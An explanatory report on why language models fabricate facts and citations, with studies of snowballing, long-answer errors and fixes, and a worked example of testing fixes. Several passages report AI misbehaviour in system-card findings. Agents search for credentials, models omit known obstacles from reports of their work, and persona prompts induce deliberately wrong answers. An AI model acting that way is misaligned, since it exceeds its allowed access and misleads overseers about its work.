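Long reference lists take too much time to check by hand. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a checker that extracts the references from a paper, searches the web and scholarly databases, and compares the title, authors and other details with what it finds. It labels a reference fake if the work doesn't exist or an important detail is wrong. The researchers compared it with GPTZero, a commercial tool, and several general models on 467 fake and 2,889 correct references from real papers. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

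| Checker | Fakes missed | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 27.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 47.7% |

Even CiteAudit's false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If 39 of 10,000 references are fake, as estimated for arXiv, the checker would catch about 37 at these error rates but also flag about 514 correct references. Only 7% of its flags would be right, so users should look up a flagged reference by hand before accusing anyone of fabrication.

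Shi and colleagues also created a larger test by altering correct references, and they argue that it represents real errors well. But GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in that test, while it flagged nearly half of the correct references from real papers. A checker's score on artificial errors therefore poorly predicts how it will handle an ordinary bibliography.

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) introduce CiteTracer, a checker that identifies which field of a reference is wrong. It has a separate category for uncertain cases, such as nicknames, blog posts and page numbers that no database lists. Of 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated, CiteTracer labelled 97.1% as fabricated and the rest as uncertain.

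That test contained no correct references, so it can't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. On artificial test data, CiteTracer wrongly labelled 3.3% of correct references as fabricated when it received them as structured data, and 6.8% when it had to extract them from a PDF. Authors should therefore check the original bibliography file if they have it. Li and colleagues advise verifying every flag by hand before making an editorial decision. Both research groups tested their own tools, so an independent comparison would be useful.

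### Sanctions and editorial checks

Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of *The Lancet* audit. The audit recommends that publishers check references at submission and screen papers they have already published.

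Some conferences now reject papers outright for fabricated references. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected more than 600 submissions for this reason, and Li and colleagues report that ICML and ACM CCS, two other computer science conferences, have announced similar policies.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, saying that every author is responsible for a paper's whole contents, however they were produced. After the ban, another venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints, according to CERN Courier (2026).

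Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. A chatbot's instruction left in the text would easily meet that standard. A single reference that nobody can find is weaker evidence, because such references also appeared before ChatGPT.

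## Details invented to keep a text or story consistent

The model invented the workshop fire in the company history because a fire suited the story. It can make the same kind of error in factual texts. Each sentence it writes becomes input for the next, and the most likely continuation is usually one that fits the existing text.

### How one wrong detail leads to others

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elsa Brandt, an invented engineer who spent her whole career at the pump maker Sulzer in Winterthur, Switzerland. When the model has to name her employer, it gives "Sulzer" a probability of 0.45 and "Siemens" 0.35, and it happens to sample "Siemens".

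| Detail | Correct | What the model writes | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Sulzer | Siemens | Many engineers work there |
| City | Winterthur | Munich | Siemens has its head office there |
| Date | None, since she never moved | "She moved to Munich in 1988" | A move abroad usually comes with a year |
| Award | None | A Siemens prize for inventors | Biographies of engineers often end with a prize |

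The model would probably have written "Winterthur" after "Sulzer", so the wrong city isn't evidence that it lacked the correct information. An editor who replaces "Siemens" with "Sulzer" also has to check the three details that followed from "Siemens".

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such errors to associations between sequences of words. A false premise or an earlier wrong answer strengthens the association with a wrong continuation, just as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

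### Defending a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions in the first set were about whether a number was prime, and the right answer was always yes. The second set was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third was about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The right answer in both of these sets was always no.

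In tests with yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98% that way. The explanation that follows has to support that first word to be coherent. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and added that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said no.

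The table shows how many of the 500 answers were wrong, and how often in those cases the model rejected its own supporting claim when asked about it separately. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong | Claim rejected | GPT-4: wrong | Claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 97% | 442 | 94% |
| Prime numbers | 339 | 37% | 374 | 93% |
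| Senators | 153 | 64% | 435 | 74% |

The paper reports averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The result for prime numbers is the least convincing, because a model that tends to answer "no" would do so both when asked whether the number is prime and when asked whether 13 divides it. That tendency can't explain the other two sets, where the models first answered "yes" and then rejected the flight or the senator they had named.

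Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. The reasoning now came before the answer, so it was no longer a justification for a guess. But a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to further errors, and 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it labeled false when prompted separately. Changing the temperature made little difference.

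Current models often think before they answer, which should make this kind of early commitment less common but doesn't eliminate it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes "context-sensitive factual hallucinations", in which a model gets a fact wrong partway through its reasoning but gets it right when asked for that step alone. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists reusing an earlier error as a separate way for reasoning to fail.

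Tests with images show the same tendency to follow earlier text. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), questions assume that a picture contains an object that isn't there. Average accuracy across five models fell from 60.93% to 40.16% in reasoning mode, as the models tended to reason at greater length and elaborate on the false premise. Many of these failures weren't due to poor vision, since the same model could tell, before it was given the premise, that the object was absent. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports that in longer conversations about an image, models tend to stay consistent with a false statement from an earlier turn even when the image contradicts it.

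### How far an early error spreads

The senator and flight questions made snowballing likely, because a model that wrongly answered "yes" had to invent an example. Snowballing may be less likely in ordinary prose. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then changed facts in the first sentence and let the model continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The table gives the share of claims that were supported.

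| | First sentence | Second sentence | All later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Opening with planted errors | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors hardly affected the rest of the text, but few later facts in a biography depend on the exact day of birth. A wrong employer affects more of them, and the experiment provides little evidence about errors of that kind.

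Zhao and colleagues also measured whether wrong claims tend to follow each other. They found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and none between claims further apart, and concluded that errors spread only weakly. But with 9% of claims wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after a wrong one and 8% of the time after a right one. The risk roughly doubles for the claim after an error, though it soon returns to normal.

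Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in open models but interprets it very differently, concluding that larger models are less reliable. In replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model.

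That conclusion is too strong, because the larger model did better whether the previous claim was supported or not. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model's errors cluster more because it makes fewer of them at random.

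Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A model may know little about someone's childhood and get several facts about it wrong independently. To test whether one error leads to another, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the first. Where their predictions differed sharply, he made the tokens with unusually large disagreement less likely. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next one prevented 21% to 60% of the second inventions.

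This is the best evidence that the text between two claims helps to carry an error forward. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the models constant, to rule out the possibility that the stronger model was just supplying facts, but it still used that model's probabilities to choose between tokens. The author describes the result as an upper bound, not a method ready for use. The study also has a single author, was run with thinking switched off, and relied on Claude with web search to label the claims.

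### Why long answers go wrong towards the end

Longer answers have a higher error rate, and snowballing is only part of the reason. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported. That share fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

One experiment tested whether having more preceding text lowers precision. The model wrote a section on someone's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed precision in the second by only 0.24 points.

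The amount the model had to write about one subject mattered more. Combined precision was 86.0% for 400-word texts that each covered only early life or only career, and 88.3% when each text spent 200 words on each subject. The researchers call this "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add less reliable ones. For instance, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly dated his term as chief justice from 2010, while the 200-word version added, incorrectly, that he rose to the post in 2009.

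This is gap-filling caused by the requested length. The experiments used only GPT-4o and didn't look inside the model, but they suggest a simple test for users. If a 100-word biography is accurate and a 500-word one of the same person isn't, the requested length is a likely cause.

Summaries also become less faithful to the source towards the end, although the model has the document in its input and shouldn't run out of facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into fifths and scored each part from 0 to 1 on how well the source supported it. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia texts of about 7,000 tokens.

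| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary of the whole text | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Summaries of separate chunks, then merged | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The drop at the end appeared in most of the models tested and was larger in longer summaries. Summaries written by people dipped in the middle but recovered, so the drop isn't a feature of summaries in general.

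Yang and colleagues suggest that as a model writes, it pays more attention to its own text and less to the document. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one. Mistral 7B, which mostly didn't get worse at the end, gave all three about the same. This fits the explanation, but a comparison of two models can't establish it. For models that describe images, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) likewise finds more invented details late in a reply and suggests that context is a deeper cause than length.

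A detector may also score well by measuring little more than the length of an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that counting words often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do.

### The odds that a whole text is right

If a text contains 30 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The average number of errors is 0.9.

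When errors snowball, a wrong claim makes the next one more likely to be wrong, so errors are no longer independent. Suppose a text makes 30 claims, and each is wrong 3% of the time after a right claim but 30% of the time after a wrong one. The chance that the text has no errors is still 40%, because the higher rate applies only after an error. But the average number of wrong claims rises from 0.9 to about 1.2.

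The answer changes if 97% is the average accuracy over many texts, which is what most benchmarks report, because that average already includes the errors that follow other errors. If claims are again wrong 30% of the time after a wrong one, they must be wrong only about 2.2% of the time after a right one to keep the average at 97%. About 51% of texts are then flawless, while those with errors contain 1.9 on average instead of 1.5. An average score can't show which of these situations applies, so a developer should also count the texts with no errors. Anyone who finds one invented detail should read the sentences around it more carefully than the rest.

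### Stories, role-play and personas

In fiction, users want details that fit the story, whether or not they are true. This becomes a problem when the user switches to factual writing and the model continues as if it were writing fiction. For example, a user may write a story in which Thomas Tompion grows up in Edinburgh and then, in the same conversation, ask for a paragraph about him for a museum label. "Edinburgh" is now in the input, and nothing in the text marks where the story ended.

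*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the process that picks tokens, from the characters it can produce. A chatbot's helpful assistant is also a character, and in the paper's phrase, "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a model playing a Victorian doctor answers a medical question with what such a doctor would plausibly say, without first consulting a separate set of beliefs.

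That is only a description, and there is little direct evidence on how often fiction carries over into factual answers. The available experiments each address a related question.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows that a system prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B speak as the assigned historical figure in every reply, and Qwen 3 8B in 96.3% of replies. Their replies scored about 59 out of 100 for matching the figure's worldview, compared with 87 and 83 after fine-tuning. These ratings measure how well the model plays the part and don't count factual errors.

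*FURINA* (2025), a role-play benchmark, reports a trade-off between role-playing performance and reliability. But it counts any departure from the assigned character as a hallucination, so a model that drops its role to give an accurate answer could score as less reliable.

Simhi and colleagues also used personas in prompts that made models get questions wrong that they could otherwise answer. One prompt describes a weak test-taker called Bob, who faces a very hard exam and needs only 50% to pass. Neutral prompts caused such errors too, so a wrong answer given in character doesn't prove that the character caused it.

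A user's profile can have a similar effect even when no fiction is involved. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that profiles and stored histories in the input bias factual answers towards content that suits the user. An easy way to check for this is to repeat the question with the chatbot's memory switched off.

Training on fiction that reads like fact has a more lasting effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on confident documents about things that don't exist, then asked them whether names were real or fictional. The score is the average probability of "real" for real names minus the average for fictional names, so 1 is perfect. For invented names, the score fell from 0.938 to 0.620, and the models gave those names a 34% probability of being real. For well-known fiction, it fell from 0.992 to 0.925. A developer who fine-tunes a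 model on a company's fictional case studies should therefore label them as fiction and test whether the model later presents them as real.

### The case for narrative invention

*Confabulation* argues that these inventions have value. It analysed popular hallucination benchmarks and found that hallucinated replies were more story-like and more coherent than truthful ones. People use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and the paper suggests that language models can use them in the same way.

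This is a fair argument for brainstorming, fiction and perhaps early hypotheses, where someone will later sort the useful ideas from the rest. It's weak for reference texts, because readers can't judge whether a passage is true by how coherent it is. If anything, the finding is a reason to check highly coherent passages more carefully.

It also doesn't show that the tendency towards a good story causes the inventions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to remove the model's internal representations of narrative and see whether false or unsupported continuations become less likely.

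### Checking claims away from the draft

If the surrounding text produced the error, the check should leave that text out. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a four-step method for doing this, called chain-of-verification.

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the questions and compares the answers with the draft.
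4. It writes a revised version.

The third step has several versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go, so it can repeat the draft's claims. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The factored version is better against snowballing, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their false claims only when shown them in a new session.

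As in the re-elicitation test, the questions must not contain the doubtful detail. For example, "Where did Elsa Brandt work?" checks her employer, but "Which prize did Elsa Brandt win at Siemens?" reintroduces the error because it assumes she worked there.

The method can't supply a fact the model lacks. If the model would answer "Siemens" even without seeing the draft, its separate answer will match the draft and seem to confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discusses this limit for technical fields such as engineering and combines the method with retrieval.

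### Flagging invented names during writing

Chain-of-verification works on a finished draft, but a probe can flag an invented detail while the model is still writing, before later sentences build on it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places and citations.

1. A model wrote long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible.
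2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not.
3. A probe learned to predict these labels from the model's activations at each token, near the last layer.
4. In use, the probe gives each new token a score. A name counts as suspect if any of its tokens scores high, because in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong.

A simple probe scored 0.87 (chance is 0.5) at separating invented names from supported ones in long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. A version that also made small changes to the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 and needs several extra samples, while the probe adds almost no computation. The probe flags a particular word, whereas a persona vector represents a general tendency.

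The labels are less reliable than these scores suggest. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In texts with deliberately added errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It also labelled a name as invented when the search found too little information, so a probe may learn to flag real but obscure people.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so most users of commercial chatbots can't use one. They can still compare repeated answers, but that may work less well after the first invention. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower on inventions that directly followed another than on the one that started the run. A threshold that catches the wrong employer may therefore miss the invented award that follows it.

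### Leaving details out and marking fiction

The simplest way to avoid doubtful details is to ask for a shorter text. In the planted-error test, GPT-4o's biographies had about 60 claims after the first sentence, and roughly 55 of them were right. A much shorter text would avoid most of the five or six errors but lose most of the correct facts. That loss is acceptable in a museum label, but not in research notes that somebody will check anyway. A system can keep more of the facts by writing the long version and removing only the claims that fail a separate check, along with any that depend on them.

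In tests by Yang and colleagues, splitting the document helped most with long summaries. Another of their methods, which favours the source text during writing, improved most of the summary but left the last fifth at 0.64.

When a text mixes fact and fiction, the writer can give the model a list of established facts and ask it to put every invented detail in brackets. The model may fail to bracket some inventions, so everything that isn't on the list still needs checking. Checking matters most in memoirs, because an invented scene can look like a memory. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares scenes in AI-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life. For a factual question after a story or role-play, starting a new conversation is safer than telling the model that the story is over, because it removes the story from the input.

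### What these fixes cost in creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative, but found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that the effect depends on the method. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on programming problems, and tested three of the models on writing stories that had to meet up to 39 constraints. For programming, they measured how many techniques in a solution did not appear in human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely the text repeated sequences of two to four words.

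| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | Mostly 2–4% higher, up to 12.5% for the smallest model | 2–8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | 2–8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from a later layer's, to favour facts that emerge late in the network. The researchers suspect this also removes unusual ideas, because early-layer activations best predicted creative solutions. Chain-of-verification may help because its questions make the model consider alternatives.

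The effects are small, and a story with more varied wording can still be duller. None of the methods much changed how well the models met the constraints. On this evidence, a novelist has little reason to avoid using chain-of-verification to check historical background, though it would make no sense to use it on the invented parts.

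## Choosing a fix for a working system and testing it

People who maintain a working system usually face several patterns of fabrication at once and have to decide which to tackle first. The museum, its assistant and all the numbers in the example below are invented, but the calculations work the same way for a real system.

### Counting and sorting the fabrications

Suppose the clock museum has an assistant that answers visitors' questions from its catalogue, guidebooks and notices. A staff member picks 400 recent replies at random, including refusals, and checks every claim in them. Sixty replies, or 15%, contain a fabrication.

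A different sample would give a slightly different rate. For a share p of n replies, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that is 15% plus or minus 3.5 points, or about 12% to 19%. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for mistakes in checking. Automated checkers reject many sound claims, so a person should confirm each rejection before counting it.

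The staff member then sorts the 60 replies by pattern, using the tests that distinguish one pattern from another. A reply with several inventions is sorted by the earliest one.

| Pattern | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | The retrieved pages don't give the number of visitors in 2019, but the assistant states one. | 24 |
| Attribution error | The assistant correctly says that the renovation took eighteen months, but links to the opening hours. | 15 |
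| Recall failure | The retrieved pages don't say where Tompion was born. The assistant answers "Edinburgh", although the model names Bedfordshire when asked in some other wordings. | 12 |
| Fictional coherence | In a description of a clock, the assistant adds an apprentice who scratched his initials inside the case. | 9 |

### Which fix to try first

Gap-filling is the largest group, and the retrieved text also lacked the answer in the 12 recall failures. A sufficiency check could therefore help with up to 36 of the 60 replies. If the retrieved pages aren't enough to answer the question, the system searches again, and it declines to answer if the second search also fails.

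If this worked every time, 24 fabrications would remain, a rate of 6%. Checking every citation against its source could remove at most 15, leaving about 11%. Removing all the added details would leave about 13%.

Before building anything, the staff member should look for the 24 missing answers in the museum's documents. If 15 are there and nine are not, better searching can find the 15, but the assistant can only decline to answer the other nine questions until somebody writes the facts down. Training the model to decline would be a poor first choice because it would not help find the 15 answers the museum already has.

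The choice also depends on how much harm each type of error does. A wrong link is a nuisance in a visitor guide but could be the most harmful error in a legal brief. If a wrong source did three times as much harm as any other fabrication, the 15 attribution errors would count as 45, more than the 36 that better searching could fix, so the citation check should come first.

### Testing the change

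The test needs new questions because answers vary from run to run. If the staff member reran only the 60 questions that went wrong, the results would probably improve even without a fix. For example, if the assistant fabricates on each of those questions half the time, a rerun with no changes would give about 30 fabrications instead of 60.

After the fix, 36 of 400 fresh replies contain a fabrication, or 9%. The rate has dropped by 6 points, and the 95% interval for the drop is

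(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The fix very probably helped, but the museum can't tell whether it made a small difference or removed most of the fabrications.

A better design is to run the old and new versions on the same fresh questions. Suppose that, of 400 questions, both versions fabricate on 20, only the old one on 40, and only the new one on 16. The totals are still 60 and 36, but the margin is now 1.96 × √(40 + 16 − (40 − 16)²/400)/400, or 3.6 points. The interval narrows to about 2.4 to 9.6 points because both versions answer equally hard questions.

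OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this design to compare two models. OpenAI took 54,218 earlier tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation as it was, and had both models write the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, 400 tasks would have been expected to produce less than one flag for either model, so testing for rare errors requires a far larger sample.

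Small improvements also require a large sample to confirm. If a further change reduced the rate from 9% to 7%, testing about 1,400 replies from each version would give the museum an interval for the difference that excluded zero only about half the time.

Whoever labels the replies should not know which version wrote them. The old version should also be retested, because its earlier score may come from a different setup. For example, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

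### Whether the errors fell or only moved

The total number of errors can fall even when one kind of error has become more common, or just because the system answers fewer questions. The staff member therefore sorts the new replies in the same way and counts refusals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 24 | 5 |
| Attribution error | 15 | 20 |
| Recall failure | 12 | 5 |
| Fictional coherence | 9 | 6 |
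| **All fabrications** | **60** | **36** |
| Refused, though the documents contain the answer | 8 | 19 |
| Refused, and the documents don't contain the answer | 12 | 21 |
| Answered without a fabrication | 320 | 324 |

Gap-filling fell by 4.75 points, with an interval of about 2.2 to 7.3, so the fix worked as intended. The rise in wrong sources could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 4.1. It is still worth watching, because the assistant now receives more pages that it could credit wrongly.

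The assistant produced 24 fewer fabrications but refused 11 more questions that it could have answered from the documents. On these counts, the change is worthwhile if a fabrication does at least half as much harm as a needless refusal, which is easily true for most uses. Wrong sources now make up 20 of the 36 remaining fabrications, so the citation check comes next, followed by another test with new questions.

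The breakdown matters because the overall rate can fall while one type of flag increases. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra received minor flags on fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol (13.62% compared with 19.46%), but it received more flags for searching for credentials.

For longer replies, the table should also include the number of correct claims. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports this number alongside the error rate for GPT-5 and earlier models. The standard version of GPT-5 got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but it also gave fewer correct claims per reply, 5.9 instead of 6.8. The thinking version got 4.5% wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, with a smaller drop in correct claims per reply, 7.2 instead of 7.7.

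### A first fix for each pattern

The table is a starting point for a system in which one pattern dominates.

| Pattern | Telltale sign | Confirming test | First fix | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | A specific answer that the input doesn't contain | Delete the relevant sentence from the document and ask again, or try many paraphrases | Search for the fact, and decline if the search fails | Refusals of questions the system could have answered |
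| Attribution error | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim | Open the source and read the relevant part | Let software insert references from a database, and check each claim against its source | Loss of some supported claims |
| Recall failure | A wrong answer about a well-documented fact | Try ten paraphrases and look for a right answer that is hard to guess | Let the model think first, or look the fact up | Invented intermediate facts, and in some models fewer refusals |
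| Fictional coherence | A detail that suits the text but has no source | Ask about it in a new conversation | Check details outside the draft and remove those that fail | Shorter texts with fewer correct facts |

Gap-filling caused by a missing file or failed tool is a special case. The software should catch these failures before the model answers. Users who can't change the system can still run most of the tests and apply some of the fixes by hand, such as pasting in the missing document.

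### How fixes affect each other

Search supplies facts that the model lacks, but it also gives the model new opportunities to cite the wrong page. A developer who adds search should therefore add a citation check at the same time, or at least start counting wrong citations.

Adding search can also make a model less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined far fewer questions when it was given retrieved documents, and some of its extra answers were wrong. A refusal prompt that works well without search may need changing once search is added.

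Training a model to decline reduces guesses, but it can also suppress facts the model would recall under better conditions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without thinking and 70% of the time with it. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it can think. Refusal examples made before the developer switches thinking on would teach the model to refuse this question permanently. The experiment by Wei and colleagues showed that the loss can be large.

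Thinking can carry the risk that a model declines too rarely, because reasoning training has made some models decline less. A sensible order is to improve search and recall first, then set how readily the model declines, and finally check citations in the finished reply. This order follows from how the fixes work, but a developer should still make one change at a time and measure the result after each, to see which ones helped.

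Changes not aimed at factual accuracy can also affect fabrication. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its replies to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter.

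This may not contradict the finding that shorter biographies are more accurate. In that experiment, the same model wrote texts of different lengths, whereas OpenAI changed the model itself, including its tone, so the errors may not be due to length.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers sensitive conversations, reports an earlier, less clear case. Between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all 4,326 questions, the formula for two separate samples gives a margin of error of about two points for each change. The rise in hallucinations is then probably real, but the drop in accuracy could be chance. Both cases are reasons to rerun fabrication tests after every update, whatever its purpose.

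### How current models score

Published scores can help narrow the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is especially useful because one company tests models from many developers in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

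Its hallucination rate measures errors among questions not answered correctly, which here include partly right answers. Its net score, from −100 to 100, weighs right answers against wrong ones. At the start of November 2026, the leading models were:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |
| Highest net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |

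Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable gets more questions right, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. It would be the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

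Gemini 4 Argon has a low rate, but it must have got fewer than half of the questions right, since its net score is not among the top three. A large part of its caution therefore means giving fewer answers. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had a profile more like Fable's. It got more questions right than its competitors but also answered wrongly more often and declined to answer less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

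The best score on this test has risen to 54, from slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Across 86 models, scores on published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that models haven't simply memorised the published ones.

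These rankings go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new models on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

Developers' own tests are harder to compare because they use different questions and measures. Anthropic's missing-attachment test counts how often a model avoids making things up, while OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra count failures.

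| Model and date of its report | Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error | Replies with any error, and replies that repeat the reported error | Both lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tasks that need search when the search tool is unavailable | Final replies that don't mention the problem | About a tenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |

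OpenAI warns that the rates in its chart of user-reported errors are much higher than in ordinary use, because the test consists of conversations in which a model had already made an error. The test is good for comparing two models but doesn't measure how often a user should expect an error.

The improvement with broken tools may not extend to other obstacles. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A team that uses these models as agents should check the agents' reports against a log.

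Most of these scores don't separate the causes of fabrication. AA-Omniscience, for example, counts a wrong answer the same whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. Some tests do separate the situations in which errors occur. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic scores invented facts and invented inputs separately for Claude Mythos Preview. A Google benchmark has separate tests for how well a model answers from its weights, uses search and handles images. Google's own model came first on that benchmark, as Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out. Neither Anthropic's scores nor Google's tests show whether a wrong answer from the weights was a missing fact or a recall failure.

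Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis also runs, is closer to everyday work with documents. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to any that contains a serious fabrication, even if the rest is correct.

In the museum's first sample, 24 of the 60 fabrications were wrong sources or added details, which a test of short factual questions doesn't measure. The museum would learn more by running its own 400 questions through two or three candidate models than by picking the model with the lowest published fabrication rate.
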